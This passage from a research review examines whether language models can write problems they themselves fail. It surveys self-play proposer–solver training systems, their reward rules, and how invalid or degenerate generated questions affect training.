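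Their better suggestions start from the answer and use a calculation that is much easier in one direction than the other. One is to pick two prime numbers, multiply them, and ask for digits of the primes. In a small version, a proposer could multiply 4,001 by 9,439 to get 37,765,439 and ask for the smaller factor. The proposer does one multiplication, but a solver that tries the primes in order needs about 550 divisions.

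A model can also answer a problem correctly as the proposer and then fail it as the solver by chance. Suppose it gets the problem right in a fraction s of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it writes a correct answer and then fails as the solver is s(1 − s), which is never more than 25%. A proposer can exceed that limit by attempting the problem many times and writing down its most common answer. If s is 0.4 and the wrong answers are scattered, that answer will almost always be right, and the solver will still fail 60% of its single attempts. Long calculations make such failures more likely. A solution with 40 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, is entirely right only about 45% of the time.

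Recall can fail in a similar way. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that a model can rank the correct answer to a factual question above the wrong ones yet never produce it in 1,000 attempts. Hypothetically, a proposer could recall a fact while writing about a little-known director, then ask which director the fact describes, and the solver could fail to produce the name.

So a model can write a valid question with its correct answer and still answer it incorrectly later. But most of these methods don't require the proposer to have information specific to its own solver, because factoring and 40-step calculations are hard for other models too.

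Models also unintentionally write questions that they get wrong. *MathDuels*, the April 2026 benchmark of model-written problems, includes two examples. Kimi K2.5 asked how many subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 contain no two numbers that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. It gave the answer as 199, but the correct answer is 98, which 16 models found. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a valid problem about an integration operator and got it wrong, while 15 of the 17 models that the paper counts got it right.

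A proposer with privileged knowledge would look for problems like these, since the author failed them and most other models didn't. But both authors submitted their wrong answers as correct, so they evidently didn't know they were wrong. Either mistake could also have been a random slip that the model wouldn't repeat.

### The questions models write by default

An author's wrong answer key can hide its own failures. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models each write a benchmark and then take all seven. Since some benchmarks were harder than others, they used a relative score:

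relative score = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the seven models.

Self-bias here means a model's relative score on its own benchmark minus its relative score on a human-written one. It averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the seven models averaged 60% on a mathematics benchmark, a self-bias of 0.103 would add about 6 percentage points to the score of the model that wrote it.

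This is close to the own-weights advantage with the sign reversed. Dividing by the average removes most of the effect of the benchmark's difficulty, and subtracting the human-written result removes the effect of the solver's ability. The seven relative scores on any benchmark must average 1, so if the author gains 0.103, the other six lose an average of about 0.017 each. On this scale, models therefore scored about 0.12 higher on their own mathematics problems than on other models' problems.

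Most of this came from the answer keys. When Yuan and colleagues kept human-written questions and replaced only the answers with a model's own, that model's relative score in mathematics rose by 0.092, because it often repeated its mistakes and they were marked correct. When they instead used the model's questions, reworded and answered by OpenAI's o3-mini, the rise was only 0.025. Having the model reword human-written questions added 0.021. The models therefore still seem to have found their own questions slightly easier when the answers came from elsewhere, although o3-mini is an imperfect substitute for a human answer key.

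In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency, mainly in translation. Models scored better on test material they had written, even when the researchers asked for varied material, because each model's style made its texts alike.

Neither group asked the models to write questions they would fail, so these results only describe what a proposer writes by default. A model without that instruction will tend to choose topics and wording it handles well. That tendency may partly explain why models that were asked for questions they would fail wrote such easy ones.

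### Finding the edge of its own behavior

The informal test does not show whether models, given a precise task and a starting point, can find where their behavior changes. In September 2025, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested this on seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*.

In one task, the model read a person's age and education level and predicted whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers collected its predictions for all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 education levels, so they knew exactly where its predictions changed. They then asked the model to edit each case so that it would make the opposite prediction, and tested the edited case in a new conversation.

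When the models could make any edit to the income data, an average of 97% of their edits changed the prediction. This fell to 36% when the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work. Across this task and two similar ones about house prices and heart disease, the models found a smallest possible edit in an average of only 14.9% of cases, and no model exceeded 32% on any of the three.

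The high figure for unrestricted edits came partly from changes so large that they could hardly fail. When o3 had to edit a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Mayne and colleagues measured this overshoot as

excess distance = distance to the model's edit − distance to the nearest case that changes the prediction,

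where 1 is the full span of the dataset. For o3 on house prices, the average was 0.42 with unrestricted edits. When it had to make minimal edits, the successful ones had an average excess distance of only 0.01, but most edits didn't change the prediction at all.

A proposer faces a similar difficulty. It can easily write a problem that is far too hard, just as o3 could easily describe a mansion. But to write a problem that the solver only just fails, or solves half the time, it needs a rough estimate of the solver's limit. When the models in this experiment aimed for precision, they usually undershot. A proposer that did the same would write a problem meant to be slightly too hard, and the solver would answer it correctly.

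Mayne and colleagues checked some simpler explanations for the failures. On the income data, 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question, which suggests that its predictions were not too unstable to have a clear boundary. Trouble telling which of two edits was smaller may have held back some of the models, but o3 picked the closest of four cases correctly every time in a separate test.

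The remaining explanation is that the models didn't predict their own responses. The researchers found no explicit attempt to do so in 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B, a version of Llama trained to reason. The model often wrote as if some other system were making the predictions. When the researchers gave it a six-step plan that included predicting its own response to each candidate edit, its success rate on house prices barely changed, from 21.4% to 23.3%.

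In this experiment, Mayne and colleagues measured where a model's prediction changes, but a changed prediction need not be an error. A model could correctly predict that a 25-year-old earns less than $50,000 and that a 45-year-old with the same education earns more. A proposer also has to know the right answer and predict the result of a long solution instead of a yes or no, which probably makes its task harder. The researchers didn't ask models to make edits for one another, so the results don't show whether another model would have done any better.

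### Showing a model its failures

Models are much better at writing questions they will get wrong when they have a record of their past mistakes. In an early example, *See What LLMs Cannot Answer*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 189 questions that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had failed, and asked it to describe what the failures had in common. It proposed 14 patterns, such as errors in counting letters or parsing long sentences.

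GPT-4 then used each pattern to write 40 new questions. People checked its answers and gave written feedback, which it used to revise the pattern. After two rounds, the researchers dropped any pattern if GPT-4 consistently answered more than half of its questions correctly. GPT-4 used the remaining eight patterns to write 2,400 questions on 30 topics, and the researchers kept the 1,835 whose answers they could check reliably. GPT-4 answered 45% of them correctly.

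One revised pattern included an instruction to avoid fact-based questions that require no complex analysis of language. Models in Ezra and colleagues' work wrote questions much like these when they had no record of their own failures. GPT-4 needed feedback to move away from such questions.

The 55% failure rate partly reflects selection, because the researchers had already removed the patterns on which GPT-4 failed less than half the time. GPT-4 turned particular mistakes into a general description and wrote new questions that fit it. Both abilities are useful to a proposer, but the information about where GPT-4 fails came from the original 189 failures and the people who checked its answers.

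Other models shared GPT-4's weaknesses. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 24% of the same questions correctly and Llama-3-70B answered 23%, so both did worse than GPT-4, which the questions were meant to defeat. The comparison probably favors GPT-4 somewhat, because it helped people write the answer key and graded the other models. Still, several of the patterns involve manipulating letters, which is hard for any model that reads text as tokens.

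Brown, Balehannina and colleagues automated most of this process in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (March 2025). They gave a target model an existing benchmark and recorded its reasoning and which answers were right. A second model, the profiler, read these records, proposed a failure mode and wrote new questions to test it. The program ran the target on the new questions, kept those the target got wrong, and grouped them into descriptions of where the target fails.

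In one version, GPT-4o-mini was both profiler and target. It wrote one question about the true shape of a falling raindrop, with the familiar teardrop as an option, and another about the accuracy standard in a merger agreement. Like Gemini's question about berries, the raindrop question relies on a popular misconception. But here the program checked the target's answers and discarded the questions it got right. A model can therefore find its own failures by trial and error without being able to predict them. Brown and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o-mini failed its own questions before this selection, or how well another profiler would have done against the same target.

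They do report such a comparison for Llama-3.1-70B, on a task where the target estimates the probability of future events. The profiler tried to find questions on which the target's estimates contradict each other. If the target gives event A a 60% chance, and event B a 50% chance if A happens, it should give a 30% chance to both happening. If it gave 50% instead, it would score about 0.32 on the paper's measure of inconsistency, where higher is worse. The table gives the scores that two profilers reached.

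| Profiler | Score with GPT-4o as target | Score with Llama-3.1-70B as target |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.33 | 0.37 |

DeepSeek-R1 was much better than Llama at finding Llama's contradictions, with a lead of 0.34. This could simply mean that DeepSeek-R1 is the better profiler, so the results for GPT-4o are a useful baseline. DeepSeek-R1 led Llama by 0.29 when GPT-4o was the target. If Llama had privileged knowledge of its own weaknesses, that lead should have been smaller when Llama was the target, but it was larger. Under the additive assumptions behind the own-weights advantage, Llama's advantage is 0.29 − 0.34, or −0.05. These figures have no error margins, and a contradiction isn't the same as a wrong answer, but they show no sign that shared weights helped, and using a stronger profiler made a large difference.

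With GPT-4o as the profiler, seeing the target's reasoning led to harder legal questions than seeing only which answers were right or wrong. It didn't generally help on questions about popular misconceptions. This makes sense if legal errors happen partway through an argument, where the reasoning reveals them, while the wrong answer alone is enough to reveal a misconception.

### Do the questions work on other models?

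If the target and most other models get a question wrong, the profiler has probably found something that is hard for models in general. Brown and colleagues tested this by giving questions aimed at one model to others. Weaker models such as Llama 3.1 70B generally also failed questions aimed at strong ones such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Legal questions in particular tended to make other models fail too.

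Some weaknesses did look more specific. Claude 3.5 Sonnet linked progress in quantum computing too closely to progress toward human-level AI, and o3-mini tended to accept false claims that the question repeated. The researchers ranked the failure modes partly by how weakly they correlated with the models' general ability, so the ranking favors specific weaknesses like these.

The selection step can make questions look more specific to the target model than they are. Suppose the target and another model each solve certain questions half the time, and the program keeps those the target fails on a single attempt. The target's recorded failure rate on the selected questions is then 100%, while the other model's is 50%, although the questions are equally hard for both. If the target tried the selected questions again, its failure rate would fall to about 50%. A developer should therefore compare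 models on new attempts, not on the attempts used to select the questions.

### Writing hard problems for other models

Models can write problems that other strong models fail to solve, even without a record of failures to work from. In *MathDuels*, each model wrote instructions for composing a hard problem, followed them, and then revised the problem to make it harder. An independent check removed 11 of the 570 problems. Of the remaining 559, 39% were solved by every other model, so they were too easy to reveal a weakness in any of them. But the other models solved only 62.9% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's problems on average.

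Solvers got 5.1% of problems wrong when the four best authors wrote them in one step, 9.5% when the authors wrote instructions first, and 25.0% when they also revised the problem. The authors received no information about the solvers between these steps, so they must have relied on general knowledge of what makes a problem hard.

Being good at solving problems didn't make a model good at writing them. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh of the 19 models as a solver and last as an author. Gemini 3 Flash with low reasoning effort ranked last as a solver but eighth as an author.

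Weak problems often looked harder than they were. GPT-5.2 wrote a topology problem full of advanced terms, which 17 models solved. It also wrote a two-sentence problem about coloring the corners of a 12-sided figure, which only 11 solved. A solver that recognized the right method for the topology problem could apply it directly, but the coloring problem gave little indication of which method to use. An author that judges difficulty by how advanced a topic sounds would choose the topology problem, which was the easier of the two.

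None of this measures whether a model can write a problem that it will itself get wrong, because the models that write problems never attempt their own. The answers they submit are a kind of attempt, but each model has information about how it built the problem and may have started from the answer.

*ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, August 2026) sets a more precise target. A model called the asker has to write a mathematics problem that exactly one of two solvers gets right. Before writing the problem, the asker gives both solvers four practice questions and sees a summary of each reply. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then solves the problem three times. If all three answers agree, the program treats that answer as the correct one.

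In one session, Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the asker, and its solvers were a 3-billion-parameter Mistral model and Qwen3.5-27B. Both solved its first two practice questions. The third asked how many eight-letter sequences of A, B and C avoid the pair "AB". The Mistral model answered 1,393, but the correct answer is 2,584. From this single mistake, Gemini concluded that the Mistral model had trouble setting up such counts. Its final problem targeted this likely weakness by asking for the number of six-letter sequences of A, B, C and D with the same restriction. The Mistral model failed again and Qwen succeeded.

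Across 20 solvers and 190 pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 44.9% of sessions, Qwen3.5-27B in 37.4% and Qwen3.5-4B in 27.2%. When Gemini wrote 50 problems without practice questions, and the researchers tried each one on every pair, the success rate fell to 16.3%. Both solvers got the problem right in 81.7% of cases. Part of the drop comes from using the same 50 problems for every pair instead of writing one for each, but Gemini couldn't have tailored them without information about the solvers. Its problems were usually too easy, as were those of the models that Ezra and colleagues tested.

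Pratt and colleagues don't report how askers do against themselves. But Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-27B were both askers and also among the 20 solvers, so each must have written problems for itself without being told. Each solver belongs to 19 pairs, and each asker had ten sessions with every pair, so there should be 190 sessions for each of the four combinations of asker and solver. That is enough to calculate an own-weights advantage. With failure rates near 0.4, its standard error would be about 0.04, so an advantage of 0.10 would probably be detectable.

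The comparison would be fairly well controlled, because both askers could question the solver before writing the final problem and an outside model would supply the answer key. But the askers were trying to separate two solvers rather than defeat a particular one, and they didn't know that one solver was a copy of themselves. A positive result would therefore suggest that a model's judgment of difficulty is biased toward its own weaknesses. To test whether a model can deliberately target itself, researchers would have to tell the asker which solver shares its weights and ask for a problem that this solver will fail.

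## What does a proposer learn from rewards based on the solver's failures?

Without information about the solver, models usually write problems that are too easy. In self-play, the proposer gets that information through its reward, so the rule for calculating the reward affects which problems it learns to write.

### From failures to a reward

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, set out the reward rules of several systems. One is Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025. It uses a single network to write and solve coding problems, and it checks the answers by running code. For a problem with a measured solve rate s, the proposer's reward is

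1 − s if s is above 0, and 0 if s is 0.

The reward is also 0 when s is 1, so the proposer gets the highest reward for a problem that the solver rarely gets right but doesn't always fail.

R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in the same year, has no answer key and relies on pseudo-labels. If a is the share of the solver's attempts that match the pseudo-label, the reward is

1 − 2|a − ½|,

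minus a penalty for writing near-duplicates. This is highest when half of the attempts agree.

If the solver gets a problem right in two of eight attempts, Absolute Zero's rule gives the proposer a reward of 0.75. R-Zero's rule bases the reward on how often the most common answer appears, whether or not that answer is right. For the same eight attempts, the proposer receives 0.5 if the most common answer appears twice and 1 if it appears four times.

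Neither rule rewards a problem on which every attempt gets the same result, because the solver would learn nothing from it. Most of these systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward for the attempt − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

When the solver succeeds on two of eight attempts, each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6, so training makes the correct solutions more likely. If all eight attempts fail, each one's reward equals the average, so training reinforces none of them.

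Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of difficulty. If the true solve rate is 0.1, the chance of eight failures in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%, and Absolute Zero's rule then treats the problem as unsolvable. For n attempts and a true solve rate of s, the average reward is

1 − s − (1 − s)ⁿ.

The last term is the chance of seeing no successes, in which case the reward is 0 instead of 1.

| True solve rate | Chance of no success in eight attempts | Average reward |
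|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 0.13 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.47 |
| 26% | 9% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.50 |
| 80% | under 0.1% | 0.20 |

With eight attempts per problem, the average reward peaks at a solve rate of about 26%. The peak is at 37% with four attempts and 6% with 64. So the difficulty the proposer learns to produce depends partly on how many attempts the developer has the compute to run.

Both rules also give the proposer no reward for finding the solver's most consistent mistakes, which steers it away from them. If the solver gives the same wrong answer in all eight attempts, Absolute Zero's rule treats the problem as unsolvable, while R-Zero's rule treats it as too easy because every answer agrees.

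Some systems do reward complete failure. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) runs a proposer, a solver and a judge on the weights of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The judge scores the solver's answers, and the proposer's difficulty reward is 1 minus the average score. On its own, this would favor unsolvable questions, so two-thirds of the proposer's reward comes from the judge's rating of the question's quality and from correct formatting. But the judge has the same weights as the solver and no answer key, so it may accept the solver's confident errors, in which case the proposer again earns little difficulty reward for the questions that expose them.

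### The solver does the measuring

None of these reward rules requires the proposer to predict anything. A proposer with different weights would receive the same reward for the same problem, so a proposer's improvement under such a reward is not evidence that it has privileged knowledge.

In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) had already trained a proposer on another model's failures. Their system, ReverseGen, first fine-tunes the proposer to write questions like those in a small starting set. A target model then answers the proposer's new questions, and the system pairs questions the target failed with questions it handled well. Training on these pairs makes the proposer more likely to write the kind of question the target fails.

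In one experiment, the proposer was Llama-2-7b and the target was Vicuna-7b. The goal was to find questions that made the target uncertain, rather than questions it got wrong. Uncertainty was measured by how much the target's ten answers to the same multiple-choice question varied. One round of training raised the share of questions that made the target uncertain from 14.3% to 23.8%. Vicuna-7b is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, so the two models were closely related but had different weights.

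The trained proposer was still not very good at writing questions that the target was uncertain about. A question counted as uncertain if the target's answers varied more than they did on the median MMLU training question. By definition, about half of those MMLU questions would pass, so a randomly drawn one would have passed about twice as often as one written by the trained proposer.

The benefit for mathematics was also small. Li, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on problems from a Llama-3-8B proposer, with and without training the proposer on failures. Training the proposer on failures lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy on GSM8K from 81.4% to 80.9% and raised it on a harder version of that benchmark from 59.0% to 59.3%.

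Shared weights might still help a proposer learn faster from the same rewards by giving it privileged knowledge of the solver. If the network has a weak internal signal that a fact is unfamiliar, questions it writes while the signal is active would earn higher rewards on average, so training could teach the proposer to rely on the signal. A proposer without it would need many rewards to learn which topics the solver finds hard. This is speculative, and the factual signals that Ashuach and colleagues measured were small.

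### How hard the problems turn out to be

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 15 rounds with their system, OPT-Zero, and measured how often the model solved problems it had written itself. In each round, the current model made eight attempts at every new problem that optimization software could solve. It failed all eight attempts on 55.7% of the problems, succeeded one to six times on 32.3%, and succeeded seven or eight times on 12.0%.

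The solver failed all eight attempts on 55.7% of the problems, which is too many to explain by chance alone. If every problem had a true solve rate of at least 10%, we would expect eight failures on no more than about 43% of them. At least a fifth of the problems must therefore have been harder than that, or broken.

Some of the problems were probably broken. The proposer writes a mathematical model and a story that describes it, but the solver sees only the story. The software confirms that the mathematical model has an optimum, but not that the story contains the same numbers and constraints. If the proposer leaves a constraint out of the story, a solver that understands the story perfectly will still get the wrong value. Before training the solver, Jiang and colleagues discard problems it never solved, which should remove many of these mismatches along with some valid but very hard problems.

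Their proposer's reward depends on the structure of the problem, such as whether the constraints share variables, and uses solve rates only indirectly. After each round, the program adjusts the desired structure to resemble problems with a solve rate between 25% and 75%. Even so, at least two-thirds of the proposer's problems fell outside that range. Matching the structure of medium-difficulty problems was evidently not enough to predict whether the solver would find a new problem moderately hard.

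Jiang and colleagues also tried training the proposer on solve rates. They paired problems the solver got right 25% to 75% of the time with problems outside that range, and trained the proposer to prefer the former. The resulting solver averaged 69.8% accuracy over six benchmarks, compared with 75.1% when the proposer wasn't trained at all and 81.6% for the main system. The solve-rate version differed from the main system in its training method as well as its reward, so the reward may not explain the lower accuracy.

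### What is lost without training the proposer

*Multi-Agent Evolve*, R-Few and *Spatial-Zero* also allow a similar comparison. R-Few (Yu and colleagues) gives the proposer a few human-written examples and trains the solver on both human-written and generated questions. *Spatial-Zero* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains models to answer questions about images of 3D scenes. Its proposer describes a scene and asks questions about it, a coder writes a program to build the scene, and software works out the answers from the scene's geometry.

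The table gives average benchmark scores in percent. The last column is the share of the full system's improvement that remained when the researchers did not train the proposer.

| System | Weights | Before self-play | Proposer not trained | Full system | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Few, mathematics | Separate | 63.3 | 68.0 | 71.0 | 61% |
| R-Few, general reasoning | Separate | 33.1 | 37.4 | 38.9 | 74% |
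| Multi-Agent Evolve | Shared | 55.3 | 57.9 | 59.9 | 57% |
| Spatial-Zero | Separate | 47.8 | 49.4 | 50.5 | 58% |
| OPT-Zero | Shared | 56.2 | 75.1 | 81.6 | 74% |

The text of Yu and colleagues' paper gives smaller losses for R-Few without proposer training, 1.9 points in mathematics and 1.0 in general reasoning, but their table implies 3.0 and 1.5. The table is probably right, because the text's figures match the table's row for a different experiment, in which the researchers skipped a short warm-up for the proposer. The text also describes the loss without proposer training as the largest of three, which is true of 3.0 points but not of 1.9, because the other two experiments each lowered the mathematics score by 1.9 points.

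Training the proposer helped in every system, but more than half of the improvement came without it. Leaving the proposer untrained lost only one to three points in R-Few, *Multi-Agent Evolve* and *Spatial-Zero*, and the researchers give no error margins for these comparisons. The 6.5-point loss in OPT-Zero is more convincing.

These losses don't show that the proposers learned about their solvers' weaknesses, because a trained proposer may just write fewer broken problems or more varied ones. In R-Few's warm-up, the proposer learns only to follow the required format, yet skipping the warm-up lowered performance in mathematics by almost two-thirds as much as not training the proposer did. In *Spatial-Zero*, removing the reward for difficulty lowered performance by 0.9 points, while removing the reward for a large and varied set of questions lowered it by 1.1.

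Li, Zhao and colleagues give an example of what their proposer learned. In three rounds, the proposer generated a question about which object was resting on top of a television, and the answer was always an alarm clock. At first it placed the other objects well away from the television. Later it placed a lantern behind and above the television and a spray can against its side. The solver's successes fell from seven out of eight to six and then four.

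The difficulty reward is 4s(1 − s), where s is the fraction of attempts the solver got right, so the three rewards were about 0.44, 0.75 and 1. With only eight attempts each time, the fall from seven correct answers to four could be chance. If the fall is real, the proposer found a good way to make the question harder, but misleading objects near the television would probably confuse other vision models too.

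Yu and colleagues' results are also consistent with the questions becoming harder in general. They took questions from different stages of R-Few's training, had Gemini 2.5 Pro supply the answers, and gave the questions to the original Qwen3-8B-Base, the model the solver had started as. Its error rate was higher on questions from later stages, even though the proposer's rewards had come from a solver that kept changing. Testing the questions on unrelated models would show how much of the added difficulty was specific to the Qwen family.

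### When difficulty is not enough

A proposer can also learn to write problems that have the right solve rate but are of little use. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a theorem-proving model, on 3,323 problems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check. For each problem the solver had never solved, a proposer wrote a related, easier one.

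The solver made eight attempts at each new problem. The proposer's basic reward was 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate on that problem, but the reward was zero if the solver never succeeded or if s was among the highest 30% in the batch. The program then multiplied this reward by a score from a third model, the guide, which judged whether the problem was clear and relevant to the unsolved problem.

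When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide, the proposer increasingly wrote long theorems whose conclusions joined many statements with "or". These made up more than 80% of its output, compared with less than 10% of the original problems. The solver had more solvable problems to practice on but made less progress on the original set. The researchers estimated that it would eventually solve 65.5% of that set, compared with 67.1% with the guide.

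In another version, the researchers also stopped showing the proposer the unsolved problems. It still wrote many problems that were difficult for the solver, but practicing on them was no better than training on the original set alone. Neither of these versions had a guide, so the difference between them came from showing the proposer which problems the solver had failed. The failed problems therefore gave this proposer useful information that it had not learned from the reward.

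A reward based on solve rates also requires the solver's answers to vary. With one training method, Bailey and colleagues' solver became nearly deterministic, so it solved most problems either every time or never. The proposer then received zero reward on almost every problem and stopped learning. The solver still had weaknesses, but the reward no longer helped the proposer find them.

### Sharing weights or separating them

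Bailey and colleagues used separate weights for the proposer and solver, as did Yu and colleagues and Li, Zhao and colleagues. But in all three systems, both roles start as copies of the same model. The proposer therefore begins with whatever self-knowledge the solver has, and their weights diverge during training. R-Few, for example, trains the proposer for five steps and then the solver for ten. By the end of those ten steps, the proposer's latest rewards are from an earlier version of the solver.

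If the proposer and solver share weights, training the solver also changes the proposer, which could make it better at writing valid problems. When Jiang and colleagues trained only the solver, the proposer more often wrote code that correctly solved its own problems.

Skill also transfers from proposing to solving. Training only OPT-Zero's proposer raised the model's average accuracy as a solver from 56.2% to 69.1%. That proposer has to write a mathematical model and working code for each problem, so it practices much of what the solver does. In *Multi-Agent Evolve*, training the proposer and judge but not the solver raised the average from 55.3% to 57.8%. Some of that gain may come from learning to put answers inside the required tags, since the evaluation scores only the text between them.

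Weight sharing complicates the comparison in the earlier table, because a proposer that shares the solver's weights still changes with every solver update after its own training stops, while a separate proposer stays fixed. If changing along with the solver is a large benefit, stopping the proposer's training should do less harm in shared designs. The table shows no such pattern. The shared systems kept 57% and 74% of their improvement, and the separate ones kept 58% to 74%. But the systems differ in many other ways, which could easily hide a moderate benefit.

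Sharing weights can also make the two roles interfere with each other. Let g_P be the direction of change that would most improve the proposer's reward, and g_S the same for the solver. If the program makes a small update in the direction g_P + g_S, the proposer's reward changes in proportion to

|g_P|² + g_P · g_S.

The first part is always positive. The second is negative when the two directions conflict, and if its magnitude is large enough, the update makes the proposer worse. The solver can get worse in the same way.

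The conflict between the roles arises because they share many weights, so a change that improves problem writing may harm solving as a side effect. Rewarding the proposer more when the solver fails does not itself train the solver to answer badly, because the proposer's update directly changes only how likely the network is to write particular problems. Chen, Wang and colleagues normalize the rewards for each role separately before combining the updates. This keeps differences in reward size from letting one role dominate, but it does not remove the conflict when the roles need opposite changes.

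*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of such interference. Its system trains on practice problems that it writes for one hard programming task. The proposer and solver share a frozen Qwen3-8B network, but each has its own adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. The researchers used separate adapters because the two roles' updates had conflicted when they shared one. This suggests that the interference is real, but two adapters also have more trainable weights than one of the same size, so part of the benefit could come from the extra capacity.

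None of the papers on these systems reports an experiment that varies only whether the proposer and solver share weights. Bailey and colleagues note that sharing would be possible in their system, but they did not try it. A suitable experiment would train the same model twice, with the same number of solver attempts, once with a single network in both roles and once with a separate network for each. After each solver update, the researchers could measure how close the proposer's next problems came to the intended solve rate, before the proposer received any new rewards. If the shared proposer stayed closer, changing along with the solver would have helped it. To show privileged knowledge, it would also have to do better than a proposer from another model family trained on the same solver's results, with the comparison repeated after swapping the two families' roles.

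## Do the problems rated hard in self-play match the solver's real weaknesses?

A proposer's reward in self-play usually depends on how often the solver's attempts succeed or how often they agree. Neither rate indicates why attempts fail. A problem that exposes a failure mode can earn a high reward, but so can a broken problem or one that requires a very long calculation.

Suppose the proposer's problem is to find the area of a rectangle with whole-number sides and a perimeter of 20. The area could be 9, 16, 21, 24 or 25. If five of the solver's ten attempts use a square and answer 25, and the others use different sides, half of the attempts agree. R-Zero gives the proposer the maximum reward at exactly that level of agreement. But the solver's arithmetic was correct, and the only useful thing it could learn is that the question is incomplete.

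On a valid problem, the vote itself can be wrong. The solver then does have a weakness, but training on the pseudo-label reinforces it.

Length can also lower the solve rate without exposing any particular weakness, because each step adds a small chance of error. A longer problem would be harder for almost any solver, even if it involved no new kind of mistake.

### Broken problems that look moderately hard

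In *Questioning the Questions* (October 2026), Li, Huang and colleagues measured how many of R-Zero's problems are valid. They ran R-Zero on two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a proposer and a solver, which trained in turn. They drew 200 of the proposer's questions at random from each round and had GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, judge whether each was valid.

The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. To keep questions of suitable difficulty, R-Zero trains the solver only on those where between 30% and 80% of the attempts agree. Only 27.64% of the round-five questions that passed this filter were valid. By these figures, an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. This makes sense if nearly all attempts agree on many of the valid questions but tend to disagree on invalid ones.

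Across the training sets of the first five rounds, 28.9% of the invalid questions were self-contradictory, 27.5% had no solution, 23.9% were ambiguous and 13.7% lacked necessary information. Counting all the questions with no solution as valid, since "none" is arguably a definite answer, would remove only about a quarter of the invalid questions.

To test whether invalid questions harm training, Li and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on each of two versions of a 1,273-question set, using the same settings. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original version, and GPT-5.6-Sol repaired them for the second, keeping the subject and changing the difficulty as little as possible. The two models performed about the same at first, but the one trained on the repaired version finished with an average of 49.91% on seven mathematics benchmarks,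 compared with 46.54% for the one trained on the original.

Training on the original questions raised the model's average by only 0.4 points from 46.17%, while training on the repaired ones raised it by 3.7. Two-fifths of the original set therefore looked suitably difficult but contributed little or nothing. The experiment doesn't show whether the invalid questions did harm or just wasted practice, because it included no run on the 766 valid questions alone. Part of the difference may also come from better pseudo-labels, since a repaired question has a correct answer that the vote can select.

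R-Zero's proposer also kept writing the same types of question. Three types made up 59.5% of a sample of 200 training questions from round five. R-Zero penalizes near-duplicates by grouping questions with similar wording, but the most common type varied enough in wording to fall into 22 groups. Even if these three types included every valid question in the training pool, about half of their questions would still have been invalid. The proposer seems to have found a few patterns that reliably split the solver's vote, whether or not they exposed a weakness.

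By round ten, the vote was almost useless as an answer key for valid questions. The solver's most common answer matched GPT-5.6-Sol's reference answer on only 2.06% of R-Zero's valid questions, though missing answers counted as wrong, so some of these failures may be formatting errors. In one sense the proposer had succeeded, because it was writing valid questions that its solver got wrong. But the training program couldn't detect the errors, so it kept rewarding the solver for repeating them. The solver's benchmark average peaked at 49.10% in round three and fell to 34.60% by round ten, well below its starting point.

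The solver was also poor at noticing invalid questions. When Li and colleagues told R-Zero's solvers to reject them, the solvers rejected only 10% to 26%. Their own system, R-Quest, first trains the solver on 1,943 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol labeled valid or invalid. It then penalizes the proposer when most of the solver's attempts call a question invalid, and withholds the reward for repeated question types. From round four onward, at least 94.5% of R-Quest's questions were valid, and its benchmark average reached 51.92% in round ten. R-Quest's solver probably learned to recognize invalid questions mostly from GPT-5.6-Sol's labels, since R-Zero's solvers started from the same base model as R-Quest's and recognized few of them. Even in R-Quest, the vote among the solver's answers was right on only 54.69% of valid questions in round ten.

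### Accurate rewards on bad problems

A more accurate measure of failure doesn't fix this. *Survive or Collapse* trained a single model as both problem writer and solver, on the task of predicting the output of Python programs. In some runs, a gate admitted a program to the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. In other runs, the pool accepted any response the software could read. The paper also varied whether rewards depended on the program's true output or on the model's own answers.

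With the gate, accuracy on new problems rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%, whichever rewards the researchers chose. Without the gate, accuracy fell below 1% in all four runs, including the one that based both roles' rewards on true outputs. The pool had filled with programs whose output depended on details such as random ordering or how decimals were displayed, and failing to predict such outputs is weak evidence of a solver's ability. In a simple artificial language where every program has one definite output, removing the gate did not cause this collapse as long as the solver's reward used the true output.

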